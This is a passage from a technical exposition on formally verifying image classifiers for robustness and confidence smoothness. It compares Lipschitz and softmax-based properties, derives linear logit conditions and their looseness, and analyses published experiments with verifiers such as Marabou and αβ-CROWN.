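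The converse fails because output-distance robustness does not restrict how suddenly the output moves. For example, a network with one input and one output could have an output of 0 at the seed input that rises in a straight line to 0.1 at a distance of 0.001 and stays at 0.1 beyond that. The output never moves by more than 0.1, so output-distance robustness holds with β = 0.1. But at a distance of 0.001, Lipschitz robustness with L = 2 permits a movement of only 0.002. A steep enough rise violates the limit for any larger L.

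Casadio and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some models have output-distance robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is possible only if the output jumps at the seed input or becomes infinitely steep there. A network built from ordinary ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so there is a limit to how steep it can be. Such a network therefore always satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L, though that L may be too large to be useful.

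Afzal and colleagues describe smoothness as a simplified instance of Lipschitz robustness. It is closer to the output-distance version, though, because τ does not shrink with the size of the change. With a radius of 16/255 and a τ of 10, smoothness allows confidence to drift nine points after a one-step change in brightness. A Lipschitz limit that reaches ten points at the full radius would allow only 0.625 points per step. The confidence of a network that is smooth in this sense can therefore still change abruptly, provided the total drift stays below τ.

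The stricter condition is also hard to prove. For one of their networks, which classifies pictures of clothing, Casadio and colleagues proved output-distance robustness on every test image but Lipschitz robustness on none. The Lipschitz result depends on the constant L they required, since a large enough L would have let some images pass.

Limits on how far an output may move also make sense for networks without labels. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used Lipschitz robustness for a network that steers a tiny glider modelled on a winged seed. The network's only output is a number that determines where the glider's centre of mass should be, so there is no label to keep constant. Their version of the property compares different outputs of the same network. Neither the verifier Marabou nor the Vehicle language supports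 this directly, so they had to build a workaround. Smoothness avoids this difficulty because C is already a known number when verification starts.

### How logit movement limits confidence

A limit on the logits also limits the confidence. Suppose that a change to the image moves each logit by at most r, up or down. Let p be the confidence in class t at the seed input, written as a fraction. By the softmax formula, the odds of class t against all the others together are

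p / (1 − p) = exp(y_t) / (sum of exp(y_i) over the other classes)

In the worst case, y_t falls by r and every other logit rises by r. This multiplies the numerator of the odds by exp(−r) and the denominator by exp(r), so the odds shrink by a factor of exp(2r). In the opposite case, they grow by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds, z, therefore changes by at most 2r.

As a function of z, the fraction p equals 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Its graph is an S-shaped curve, symmetric about z = 0 and steepest there. A move of length 2r along the z axis changes p the most when it is centred on the steepest point and runs from −r to r. The change is then

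1 / (1 + exp(−r)) − 1 / (1 + exp(r)) = (exp(r) − 1) / (exp(r) + 1) = tanh(r/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to r/2 for small r and approaches 1 for large r. The confidence can therefore move by at most 100 · tanh(r/2) percentage points, whatever the number of classes. The table gives this maximum together with the exact range for two starting points.

| r | Largest possible drift | Range from 95% | Range from 50% |
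|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 points | 94.0–95.9% | 45.0–55.0% |
| 0.5 | 24.5 points | 87.5–98.1% | 26.9–73.1% |
| 1 | 46.2 points | 72.0–99.3% | 11.9–88.1% |
| 2 | 76.2 points | 25.8–99.9% | 1.8–98.2% |

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For r = 1, dividing those odds by exp(2), about 7.39, leaves 2.57 to 1, or a confidence of 72.0%. The drift of 46.2 points occurs only when a seed input starts at 73.1% and falls to 26.9%, or the reverse.

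In a softmax classifier, the condition of Katz and colleagues implies smoothness. If each logit moves by at most β, the confidence moves by at most τ = 100 · tanh(β/2) percentage points. The loosest tolerance they tried, 0.03, would keep the confidence within 1.5 points of its starting value. Guaranteeing a τ of 10 at every possible starting confidence requires a β of at most about 0.2. Smoothness does not imply their condition, because all the logits can shift together by any amount without changing the confidences.

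The bound also gives a minimum for how far the logits moved in a known failure. When confidence on the truck rose from 51.04% to 96.57%, the logarithm of the odds went from 0.04 to 3.34, so at least one logit moved by 1.65 or more. The fall to 3.7% gives the same figure.

Percentage points are a coarse measure of change near the ends of the confidence scale. If each logit moves by at most 1, a confidence of 99.9% can fall to 99.3%. Smoothness with a τ of 5 permits this drift of little more than half a point, but the stated chance of error has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. Where such rare errors matter, a limit on how far the logits or odds may move would be more suitable than a limit on the drift.

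### Which properties imply which

*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) proves that strong robustness implies standard robustness, which implies relaxed robustness. The chain does not include smoothness, whose relation to the other properties depends on C and τ.

Smoothness guarantees the label when C − τ is at least 50, because t then keeps a majority on every altered copy. With a τ of 10, the guarantee covers all seed inputs with a confidence of 60% or more. No lower limit would be safe in general. If C − τ is 48, a copy may have 49% in t and 50% in another class. Below the limit, the label can change even when smoothness holds and the confidences hardly move. For example, a photograph at 45% horse, 40% deer and 15% ship may drift by three points to 42% horse, 43% deer and 15% ship, which changes its label from horse to deer.

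A similar guarantee holds for raw scores and doesn't require the leading class to have a majority. If every score moves by less than β and the leading score is at least 2β ahead of every other, the label can't change, because the lead over any other score shrinks by less than 2β.

For a seed input with confidence C, smoothness implies strong robustness when C − τ is at least 50, which preserves the label, and at least τ2, which keeps the confidence high enough. Strong robustness requires nothing of seed inputs with confidence below τ1, so a single τ works for every seed input if it is at most τ1 − 50 and at most τ1 − τ2. With a τ1 of 90 and a τ2 of 80, a τ of 10 is enough. With a τ1 of 57.5 and a τ2 of 30, τ must be at most 7.5, because preserving the label requires a smaller τ than keeping the confidence above τ2. A larger τ can allow the label to change or the confidence to fall below τ2.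 For example, with a τ of 25, a confidence of 95% may drop to 72%, which keeps the label but violates a τ2 of 80.

Smoothness still gives a weaker guarantee when the label can change. Any other class has at most the confidence not assigned to t, which is less than 100 − C + τ. Smoothness therefore implies relaxed robustness at that threshold or any higher one. For the photograph at 45% horse and a τ of 5, no mislabelled copy can reach 60% confidence.

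Conversely, neither standard nor strong robustness implies smoothness. If the confidence in "horse" rises from 60% to 99%, the label stays the same and the confidence stays above any reasonable τ2, but it has moved 39 points. The next table shows whether this change and three others satisfy each of the three properties, with τ = 10, τ1 = 57.5 and τ2 = 30. The numbers are confidences in horse, deer and ship, except in the last row, which is the real CIFAR-10 horse from earlier.

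| Seed input | Altered copy | Standard | Strong | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 40 / 15 | 42 / 43 / 15 | violation | trivially safe | allowed |
| 58 / 30 / 12 | 49 / 50 / 1 | violation | violation | allowed |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 99 / 0.5 / 0.5 | allowed | allowed | violation |
| Horse, 97.72 | Horse, 27.85 | allowed | violation | violation |

Strong robustness limits the drift when the seed confidence is already high. If the seed confidence C is at least τ1, the confidence stays between τ2 and 100%, so the drift is less than the larger of C − τ2 and 100 − C. With a τ2 of 80, a seed input at 95% can lose less than 15 points and gain less than 5, which amounts to smoothness with a τ of 15. With a τ2 of 30, a seed input at 60% is guaranteed only a τ of 40. Strong robustness sets no limit on the drift for a trivially safe seed input, so only a separate smoothness check limits the confidence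 in that case.

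## Replacing softmax confidence with linear conditions

To check strong robustness or smoothness, a verifier has to compare a confidence with a threshold over a whole region of inputs. The confidence comes from softmax, which most verifiers can't handle exactly, so Afzal and colleagues replace each comparison with linear conditions on the logits. The replacement is sound, meaning that any network that passes the check has the property. But the check also rejects some networks that have the property, and at many seed inputs a tight smoothness threshold makes every network fail.

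### Why most verifiers want linear conditions

Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If the property is also linear, such as y_1 > y_2, searching that piece for a violation is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The verifier Marabou splits the problem into cases according to which linear piece each unit is on, and searches each case for a violation (Wu, Isac et al., 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Marabou can only approximate functions that have no linear pieces, and the 2024 version could refine that approximation only for sigmoid and tanh.

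Softmax has no linear pieces. In the three-class photograph, with logits of 1 for deer and 0 for ship, raising the horse logit from 1 to 2 lifts the confidence in "horse" from 42.2% to 66.5%, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 93.6% to 97.6%. With three or more classes, the logits that give "horse" exactly 30% form a curved surface, so no linear condition can match "confidence above 30%" exactly. For the check to be sound, the linear condition must be stricter than the real one, not looser.

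### Two conditions on the lead

Let g be the lead of class t, meaning its logit minus the highest other logit. It is negative if another class is ahead. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(y_t) gives

Conf(x, t) = 100 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(y_i − y_t) over the other classes

S has m − 1 terms, all positive. The largest is exp(−g), which comes from the highest other logit. S is therefore at least exp(−g) and at most (m − 1) · exp(−g), so

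100 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−g)) ≤ Conf(x, t) ≤ 100 / (1 + exp(−g))

The confidence equals the lower limit when all the other classes tie, and it approaches the upper limit when one of them has nearly all of the remaining confidence. For the photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0, the lead is 3, the limits are 90.9% and 95.3%, and the actual confidence is 93.6%.

Both conditions follow from these limits, for any threshold b between 0 and 100. To guarantee a confidence below b, it is enough to keep the upper limit below b:

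if g < δ, where δ = ln(b / (100 − b)), then Conf(x, t) < b

The proof takes one step. If g < δ, then exp(−g) is greater than (100 − b)/b, which makes the upper limit less than 100 / (1 + (100 − b)/b), and that equals b. To guarantee a confidence above b, the lower limit has to exceed b:

if g > δ, where δ = ln((m − 1) · b / (100 − b)), then Conf(x, t) > b

Here (m − 1) · exp(−g) is less than (100 − b)/b, so the lower limit is greater than b.

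Each condition is a combination of linear comparisons. The lead is above δ if y_t > y_i + δ for every other class i, and below δ if y_t < y_i + δ for at least one of them. The comparisons contain no exponentials because the constant δ accounts for them, and the user computes δ once before verification starts.

Neither condition is necessary when there are more than two classes. If the lead is at least the δ for "below b", the confidence is guaranteed only to be at least 100 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−δ)), which is lower than b, so it can still be below b. If the lead is at most the δ for "above b", the confidence is guaranteed only to be at most 100 / (1 + exp(−δ)), which is higher than b, so it can still be above b. With two classes, m − 1 is 1, so the upper and lower limits are equal and both conditions are exact.

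### Strong robustness: proof at 30%, refutation at 79.4%

Strong robustness needs the "above b" condition, with b = τ2. For ten classes and a τ2 of 30, δ = ln(9 × 30/70) = ln(3.857) = 1.35. If the lead of the seed input's class exceeds 1.35 on every altered copy, the confidence stays above 30%. The lead is then also positive, so the label can't change and needs no separate condition. The same is true for any τ2 of at least 100/m. The query then has the same form as the one for standard robustness, except that in this example y_1 > y_2 becomes y_1 > y_2 + 1.35.

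If the check fails, some altered copy has a lead of 1.35 or less. This shows only that the copy's confidence is at most 3.857/4.857, or 79.4%. Suppose a copy gets 78% for horse, 21.2% for deer and 0.8% for the other eight classes together. Horse has 3.68 times the confidence of deer, which is a lead of 1.30, so the copy fails the check even though its confidence is 48 points above the threshold.

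The check can fail even when the confidence is higher than the level a pass guarantees, and this gap grows with the number of classes. The table gives the required lead and the highest confidence at which the check can still fail for ten classes, the 43 classes of the German traffic sign dataset, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Classes | Lead for τ2 = 30 | Can fail up to | Lead for τ2 = 80 | Can fail up to |
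|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 79.4% | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| 43 | 2.89 | 94.7% | 5.12 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.06 | 99.8% | 8.29 | 99.97% |

With 1,000 classes, the condition has to allow for the other 999 all tying for the second-highest score. Real classifiers seldom produce such a tie, but the gap between the top two scores isn't enough to rule it out.

The check covers every input within ε of the seed, including the seed itself, so the seed can fail it. For example, a photograph classified as 70% horse and 25% deer has a lead of 1.03. With a τ1 of 57.5 and a τ2 of 30, the check rejects it at every radius, however stable the network's confidence is. With these thresholds and ten classes, only a confidence above 79.4% guarantees that the seed itself passes.

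Relaxed robustness uses the "below b" condition, which errs in the opposite direction. At a threshold of 80, δ is ln(4), or 1.39, and the check passes if no wrong class leads by that much. In the earlier example, where "deer" had 24.13% confidence and the correct label "horse" had 20.42%, the lead was only 0.17, well within the limit. With ten classes, a failed check guarantees only that a wrong label has at least 30.8% confidence, not 80%. With 1,000 classes the figure drops to 0.4%, so a failure gives almost no information about confidence.

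### Smoothness checks that no network can pass

Smoothness requires the confidence to stay above C − τ and below C + τ, so it uses both conditions at once. Write odds(p) for p / (100 − p). The lead then has to satisfy

ln((m − 1) · odds(C − τ)) < g < ln(odds(C + τ))

A number g between these limits exists only if

odds(C + τ) > (m − 1) · odds(C − τ)

If this inequality fails, no lead satisfies both conditions. Even the unchanged seed input then fails the check, whatever the network or radius.

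For a seed confidence of 50% and ten classes, the inequality is (50 + τ)/(50 − τ) > 9 · (50 − τ)/(50 + τ). Rearranging and taking square roots gives (50 + τ)/(50 − τ) > 3, so the check can prove smoothness at this seed confidence only if τ is greater than 25. When τ is exactly 25, both limits on the lead equal ln(3). With 43 classes, τ must exceed 36.6, and with 1,000 classes, 46.9.

The requirement is weaker when the seed confidence is further from 50%. For ten classes, solving the inequality for C gives the seed confidences at which failure is certain.

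| τ | Seed confidences at which every network fails |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% to 93.6% |
| 10 | 13.3% to 86.7% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 25 | exactly 50% |

These calculations apply when C − τ and C + τ both lie between 0 and 100. If C + τ is 100 or more, only the lower condition remains. For instance, when C is 95 and τ is 10, the lower condition requires a lead of ln(51), or 3.93. A photograph at 95% horse passes at radius zero if the runner-up has less than 1.86%, so it fails if deer has 3%.

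The effect is worst for doubtful decisions, which smoothness covers but strong robustness does not. The truck picture with a seed confidence of 51.04% would fail this check at a τ of 10 even if its confidence never moved. Its altered copies show directly that its confidence does drift, so this failure is real. However, published failure rates for smoothness may include failures caused by the check rather than the network.

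In the November 2025 version of their paper, Afzal and colleagues state that if a smoothness check fails, some input has a confidence of at least one value or at most another. For a seed confidence C of 50, a τ of 10 and ten classes, the formulas give at least 14.3% or at most 85.7%. Every possible confidence falls in one of these ranges, so the failure provides no information. The same is true at this seed confidence for every τ up to 40.

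The limitation comes from using only the lead, not from smoothness. If no logit moves by more than 0.2, the earlier tanh bound keeps the drift below 10 points for any seed confidence and number of classes. A network could satisfy that bound at a seed confidence of 50% and still fail the linear check.

### Sigmoid bounds

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, reached the same limits by another route, for a property that covers all inputs instead of one seed input. They wrote softmax with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the S-shaped curve behind the earlier tanh bound. As a fraction, the confidence in class t is σ(y_t − L), where L is the logarithm of the sum of exp(y_i) over the other classes. L is at least the highest other logit and at most that logit plus ln(m − 1), so

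σ(g − ln(m − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ σ(g)

The paper's lower bound has a plus sign before the logarithm, but it should be a minus sign. With three equal logits, the printed version would give a lower bound of 66.7% for a confidence of 33.3%.

Multiplying these by 100 gives exactly the limits behind the two linear conditions. Athavale and colleagues approximate the whole sigmoid curve with 35 straight segments, each within 0.005 of the true value, because their verifier, Marabou, can handle straight segments. Afzal and colleagues fix the threshold beforehand, so they need only one point on the curve.

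Athavale and colleagues also prove how far apart the sigmoid bounds can be. Without the error of the segments, and in percentage points, the largest gap is

100 · (m − 2) / (√(m − 1) + 1)²

The widest gap is 17.2 percentage points for three classes, 50 for ten and 93.9 for 1,000. They give this growing error as the reason their method handles only networks with two to five outputs. With ten classes, the gap is widest at a lead of ln(3), where the confidence can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. This explains the limit on smoothness at a seed confidence of 50%, because the permitted band, C − τ to C + τ, must be wider than that interval.

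For a fixed threshold, the conditions Afzal and colleagues use give the same answer as the exact sigmoid bounds. In an appendix, they argue that their approximation can be tighter than those bounds, depending on the threshold, but the argument is wrong. They compare the sigmoid lower bound with the threshold itself, and their condition for the threshold to be tighter holds only when it is above the actual confidence, in which case it can't be a lower bound on that confidence.

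### Convex bounds

Tighter bounds have to use more than the highest rival's logit. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a lower and an upper limit for every logit in the region. The simplest lower bound on the confidence in class t sets y_t to its lowest value and the other logits to their highest, and the simplest upper bound does the reverse. For the copy with 78% horse and 21.2% deer, if each logit can move by at most 0.1, the confidence in "horse" must stay between 74.4% and 81.2%. This proves a τ2 of 30, although the lead-based check fails. The proof would still work if each logit could move by 1.05.

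Constant limits like these ignore how the logits vary together. Wei and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound that is a convex function of the logits and an upper bound that is a concave one. The region between these bounds is convex, so when an optimizer finds the best point nearby, that point is also the best overall. One pair of bounds comes from writing softmax as 1 divided by a sum of exponentials. Another comes from bounding the logarithm of softmax and then exponentiating the result. Where a bound has the wrong curvature, they replace the curve with a straight line between its endpoints.

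The formulas are easiest to compare with two classes. Suppose that the lead can be anywhere from −2 to 2. At a lead of 0, where the confidence is exactly 50%, their formulas give these values:

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Earlier linear bounds | 20.6% | 91.2% |
| Sum of exponentials | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Logarithm | 32.4% | 66.5% |

The earlier linear upper bound is worse here than the constant one. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is at least as tight as the one from the sum of exponentials for any number of classes. They prove the same for the lower bounds only with two classes. With more classes, the logarithmic lower bound is sometimes looser.

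The new bounds were only slightly tighter than the linear bounds when applied to confidence itself. The researchers trained five networks on handwritten digits, averaged the networks' confidences and bounded the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The average score on 100 unaltered test digits was 0.048. For changes of up to 4/256, the linear bounds guaranteed an average of no more than 0.417, and the new bounds 0.403. The average run time rose from 10.9 seconds per image to about 92, although the researchers used a general-purpose solver that was not tuned for the task.

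The bounds helped more with softmax inside a network. Self-attention layers, the main component of Transformers, use softmax to weight parts of their input. Verifiers that pass linear bounds from layer to layer can't use curved bounds, so Wei and colleagues replaced each curved bound with a tangent plane. For a medium-sized network with self-attention, the share of 500 test digits with proven standard robustness at 5/256 rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. On a film-review classifier, the increases were at most about two percentage points.

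Convex bounds built from the range of each logit become exact for any number of classes as those ranges shrink, but they are loose when the region is large. Lead-based conditions don't need these ranges and are exact for two classes at any radius, but with many classes they are loose even at a single input.

### Verifiers that handle softmax directly

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues wrote that the leading verifiers did not support a softmax layer. By 2026, at least one of them did. αβ-CROWN, which won that year's competition, handles Transformers, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, so it needs bounds for the softmax in their attention layers. It can also split a problem into smaller cases at general nonlinear functions, not only at ReLU units. In principle, a user could add softmax as the last layer of a classifier and require output t to exceed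 0.3, which is a linear condition on the new output. The verifier would still use approximate bounds on softmax, but splitting the problem can tighten them.

The standard query language has also become less restrictive. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track was available in it. But tools fell back on the older format for constructs they did not support. Most verifiers can still read linear conditions, which is why Afzal and colleagues use one even with αβ-CROWN.

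### Re-evaluating counterexamples with exact softmax

The verifier returns the altered image that broke the linear condition. To detect a false alarm, a user can run the network once on that image, apply softmax to the logits and compare the label and confidence with the original property. With τ2 set to 30, the copy with 78% confidence in "horse" is a false alarm, while the ship at 22.21% is a real violation.

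The lead alone could not have separated these two cases. With ten classes and a τ2 of 30, a copy with a lead above 1.35 always satisfies the property, and a copy with a negative lead always violates it because the label has changed. Between 0 and 1.35, the outcome depends on all ten logits. The ship falls in this range. The other nine classes share 77.79%, so the highest of them has at least 8.64%, and the lead is at most 0.94.

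The competition's check of counterexamples would not catch these false alarms, because it tests the network's output against the conditions in the query file. If the file contains the linear condition, the harmless copy violates it and counts as a correct counterexample. To catch the false alarms, the comparison has to use the exact confidence.

Athavale and colleagues carried out this step for a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Marabou had found a case in which changing only the defendant's ethnicity changed a confident prediction. Because the network has three outputs, the approximation could only place the confidence of that prediction between 82.8% and 99.9%. Running the network gave 96.9%, so the violation was real for every confidence threshold below that. A separate proof covered confidences above 99.9%, which left only the range between 96.9% and 99.9%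 undecided.

Discarding a false alarm changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "undecided", because another image in the region may still violate the property. The user can divide the region into smaller parts or try tighter softmax bounds. Dividing the region doesn't help if the seed input fails the linear condition, because one of the parts will always contain that input.

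## Checking the properties with existing verifiers, and the results

Once the confidence thresholds are replaced by linear conditions on the logits, a verifier can check strong robustness in almost the same way as standard robustness. Smoothness needs a more complicated query. Afzal and colleagues handle both by adding a few layers to the network, and they tested classifiers of digits, small colour pictures, traffic signs and photographs. Nearly all the failures they report for traffic signs are real, but many of those for digits probably come from the linear conditions rather than the networks.

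### The two queries

The query file for standard robustness describes a counterexample as y_1 ≥ y_t or y_2 ≥ y_t and so on, for every class other than the label t. For strong robustness the description is

y_1 + δ ≥ y_t or y_2 + δ ≥ y_t or …

where δ is the lead that guarantees a confidence above τ2. Strong robustness is therefore standard robustness with a required logit gap. The older version of the VNN-LIB query language had trouble even with this small change, since Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express. But a user can subtract δ from the network's score for class t, which means changing one constant in the last layer, and then run an ordinary standard robustness query for label t.

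Smoothness needs two gaps. A lead below δ_high keeps the confidence below C + τ, and a lead above δ_low keeps it above C − τ. A counterexample to the linear version satisfies

(y_t ≥ y_i + δ_high for every other class i) or (y_t ≤ y_i + δ_low for at least one other class i)

The first part describes a confidence that may be too high. It joins its comparisons with "and" because t must lead every rival by at least δ_high. The second part describes a confidence that may be too low, and it uses "or" because one strong rival is enough for that.

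The competition's format allows this mixture, since a specification may list alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But Afzal and colleagues note that most leading verifiers work best with only "and" or only "or". Adapting a verifier requires detailed knowledge of its code, which is not always public, and each new kind of property may require further changes. Afzal and colleagues therefore change the network instead of the verifier.

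A simpler way to check smoothness is to run two queries. One looks for a confidence that is too high and the other for one that is too low, and smoothness holds if neither finds anything. This requires a second run, but each query uses only "and" or only "or". The added layers are more useful for formulas with many nested parts, where the number of separate queries can grow exponentially.

### Adding the condition to the network

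Because ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, a sum of their outputs is zero if no input is positive, and positive otherwise. For strong robustness, the added layer can compute

s = ReLU(y_1 + δ − y_t) + ReLU(y_2 + δ − y_t) + …

with one term for each class other than t. With three classes and a τ2 of 80, δ is ln(8), or 2.08. The photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 gives −0.92 and −1.92 inside the brackets, so s is 0. An altered copy with logits 3, 1.5 and 0 gives 0.58 and −0.92, so s is 0.58. The confidence in "horse" on that copy is 78.6%, a real violation. The verifier now only has to prove that a single number stays at 0.

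A formula that mixes "and" with "or" needs one more step because the two represent true differently. A sum like s is 0 when every comparison holds, so "and" is true at 0, while "or" is true at a positive value. The output of one must be reversed before it can serve as the input of the other. Afzal and colleagues do this with a flip, which replaces a value v with b − v for a small constant b. They also choose a small positive tolerance η as the border between true and false. A true "and" has a value of at most η, and a true "or" has a value of at least η.

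To build the layers, write every comparison as e ≤ 0, where e is a linear expression in the logits. A comparison inside an "and" enters as η − e, which is at least η exactly when the comparison holds. A comparison placed directly inside an "or" enters as η + e, which is at most η when it holds. The two kinds of group then work as follows:

- An "and" of k parts with values v_1 to v_k is the sum of the terms ReLU(η(1 + 1/k) − v_i). If all parts are true, each v_i is at least η, so each term is at most η/k and the sum is at most η.
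- An "or" is the sum of the terms ReLU(2η − v_i). If one part is true, its v_i is at most η, so its term alone is at least η.

If the whole formula is an "or" that describes a counterexample, the final output is at least η at every counterexample, so a verifier that proves the output stays below η has proved the property. For smoothness with ten classes, the layers need only nine ReLU units for the "and" and ten for the "or", while the smallest network in the experiments has 512.

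### An example with η = 0.2

Afzal and colleagues draw the layers for a network with three outputs and this description of a counterexample:

(y_1 + y_2 ≤ 0 and y_2 ≤ 0) or (y_1 − y_3 ≤ 0 and y_3 ≤ 2)

With η = 0.2 and two parts in each group, the flip constant for "and" is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and the constant for "or" is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The table shows the calculation for the outputs (−1, −1, 0).

| Comparison | e | 0.2 − e | ReLU(0.3 − previous column) |
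|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 + y_2 ≤ 0 | −2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| y_2 ≤ 0 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| y_1 − y_3 ≤ 0 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| y_3 ≤ 2 | −2 | 2.2 | 0 |

Both "and" sums are 0, which means true. The "or" gives ReLU(0.4 − 0) + ReLU(0.4 − 0) = 0.8. This is above 0.2, so the verifier reports a counterexample, which is correct because all four comparisons hold.

The layers can also produce a false alarm. At the outputs (1.15, −1, 1), the first comparison in each group fails by 0.15, so the description is false. But each "and" sum is 0.25, and the "or" gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, again above 0.2. Afzal and colleagues prove a bound on such errors. In any reported counterexample to a property of this form, at least one group has no comparison that fails by more than 2η. They set η to 0.0001 in their experiments, so a logit comparison can be off by at most 0.0002. This shifts a confidence threshold by at most 0.005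 percentage points, which is far less than the error from the linear conditions.

A small η also makes it harder to find counterexamples with projected gradient descent, the usual attack. This attack changes the image step by step in whichever direction raises a chosen number fastest. Afzal and colleagues want to make such attacks possible for complicated properties. But the final output is exactly 0 wherever the formula is false by more than a tiny margin, so it gives the attack no direction until the image is almost a counterexample. The attack would work better using a value from an earlier layer.

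Rounding is another difficulty. Ladner and colleagues explain that when the organisers of the 2026 competition rerun a counterexample, they don't penalise it if its outputs miss the conditions by up to 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.0001, they therefore wouldn't penalise a counterexample whose output is 0, even though 0 means no violation. Anyone using the added layers under such rules would need a larger η or a rescaled output.

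### The test cases

Afzal and colleagues took their networks and queries from the competitions of 2021 to 2024. All the radii below are ℓ∞ distances.

| Dataset | Networks | Cases | Radius | Trained to resist altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3 | 90 | 0.03 and 0.05 | no |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 8 | 305 | 1/255 to 16/255 | yes |
| German traffic signs | 3 | 45 | 1/255 to 15/255 | no |
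| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 18 | varies | no |

The paper reports 8,870 benchmarks, where a benchmark is one network paired with one property file. The table lists only 458 cases, so the benchmark count must include each case about 19 times on average, with different properties and thresholds. There are even fewer different images. The digit cases use 15. The traffic-sign cases use three per network, according to Ladner and colleagues, or nine in total, each at five radii.

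The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 13.16 million ReLU units. Many of its queries needed more than the GPU's 32 GB of memory, so the team ran them on a CPU with 64 GB. For standard robustness, the verifier proved 6 of the 18 cases, found a counterexample in one and ran out of time in 11. In the counterexample, a change of at most 0.00001 to an image of a carpenter's kit, originally classified with 94.0% confidence, made the network classify it as an "abacus" with 38.23% confidence. For relaxed robustness, the verifier timed out on this case at thresholds of 60 and 80 and proved it at 90 and 95. The dataset-by-dataset results for strong robustness and smoothness do not include ImageNet, the dataset used with VGG-16. The experiments therefore show that the method can run on a network of this size, but not that it can settle the two stricter properties there.

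### αβ-CROWN and Marabou

Afzal and colleagues compared two verifiers, Marabou and αβ-CROWN, only on the digits because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the other networks. Marabou accepts complicated properties directly through a programming interface, so they tried it both with and without the added layers. They tried αβ-CROWN only with the layers because it has no comparable interface.

αβ-CROWN with the layers timed out least, and Marabou did better with the layers than without them. The second result is the better evidence for the encoding, because the verifier stays the same and only the form of the property changes. αβ-CROWN's advantage over Marabou could come entirely from its own methods, which combine attacks with fast bounds on the network's outputs. A test of αβ-CROWN with and without the layers is missing, although strong robustness would allow one, since it needs only a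 shifted score.

Their results for another property suggest that complicated formulas are harder to verify. Top-2-relaxed robustness allows the label to change as long as the two highest-scoring classes remain the same two. Every case with standard robustness also has this weaker property, yet on the CIFAR-10 pictures the verifier proved standard robustness in 220 of 305 cases and the weaker property in only 157. So in at least 63 cases the weaker property holds but the verifier failed to prove it. Timeouts rose from 41 to 120. On the much smaller digit networks, the verifier proved the weaker property more often than standard robustness, in 74 of 90 cases compared with 63.

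### Results for strong robustness

For the main test, Afzal and colleagues set τ1 to 57.5, the average confidence over all the seed inputs, and tried τ2 values of 30, 35 and 40. This average isn't typical of either the digits, at around 23%, or the traffic signs, at 100%, because it combines the two.

On CIFAR-10, failures became more common and proofs less common as τ2 rose, while timeouts hardly changed. A higher τ2 is a stricter requirement, so this trend confirms that the method behaves consistently but provides little information about the networks. Some of the additional failures may also be false alarms, because at a τ2 of 40 the linear check can reject a copy whose confidence is as high as 85.7%.

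The traffic-sign failures don't depend on the approximation. All the seed inputs have 100% confidence, so none is trivially safe. For standard robustness, the verifier found a counterexample in 42 of the 45 cases, ran out of time in three and proved none. A changed label violates strong robustness whatever the value of τ2, so all 42 cases also fail strong robustness. At a τ2 of 40, the verifier reported one more violation. The counts for relaxed robustness were the same as for standard robustness at every threshold up to 98. The network can be very confident in these errors, as when it classified the 80 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence.

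The design of these networks may explain their extreme confidence. Ladner and colleagues describe them as binary networks, which restrict many or all of their parameters to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. A score that adds up thousands of such terms can easily exceed the next highest score by ten or more. With 43 classes, a lead of 10 means a confidence of at least 99.8%. Results from nine images and three networks of this unusual kind may not apply to traffic-sign classifiers in general.

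The 90 digit cases are all trivially safe at a τ1 of 57.5. They make up a fifth of the combined total for digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs, and they inflate its pass rate. In the separate digit test with a τ1 of 22, Afzal and colleagues tried τ2 values of 15, 17 and 20. At 17 and 20, every case either failed or was trivially safe, and they conclude that these networks are not strongly robust at those thresholds. But the thresholds are close together, so a digit that starts at 23% confidence violates a τ2 of 20 after losing three percentage points.

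### Results for smoothness

Afzal and colleagues tested smoothness with τ values of 5, 10, 25 and 40. The CIFAR-10 networks passed more often as τ increased. On digits and traffic signs, almost 99% of cases failed, which the team calls "highly unsmooth behavior".

This description is justified for traffic signs. When the label changes, the original class has at most 50% confidence. For a seed input that started at 100%, confidence has fallen by at least 50 points, which violates smoothness at all four thresholds. The 42 counterexamples to standard robustness are therefore also real counterexamples to smoothness.

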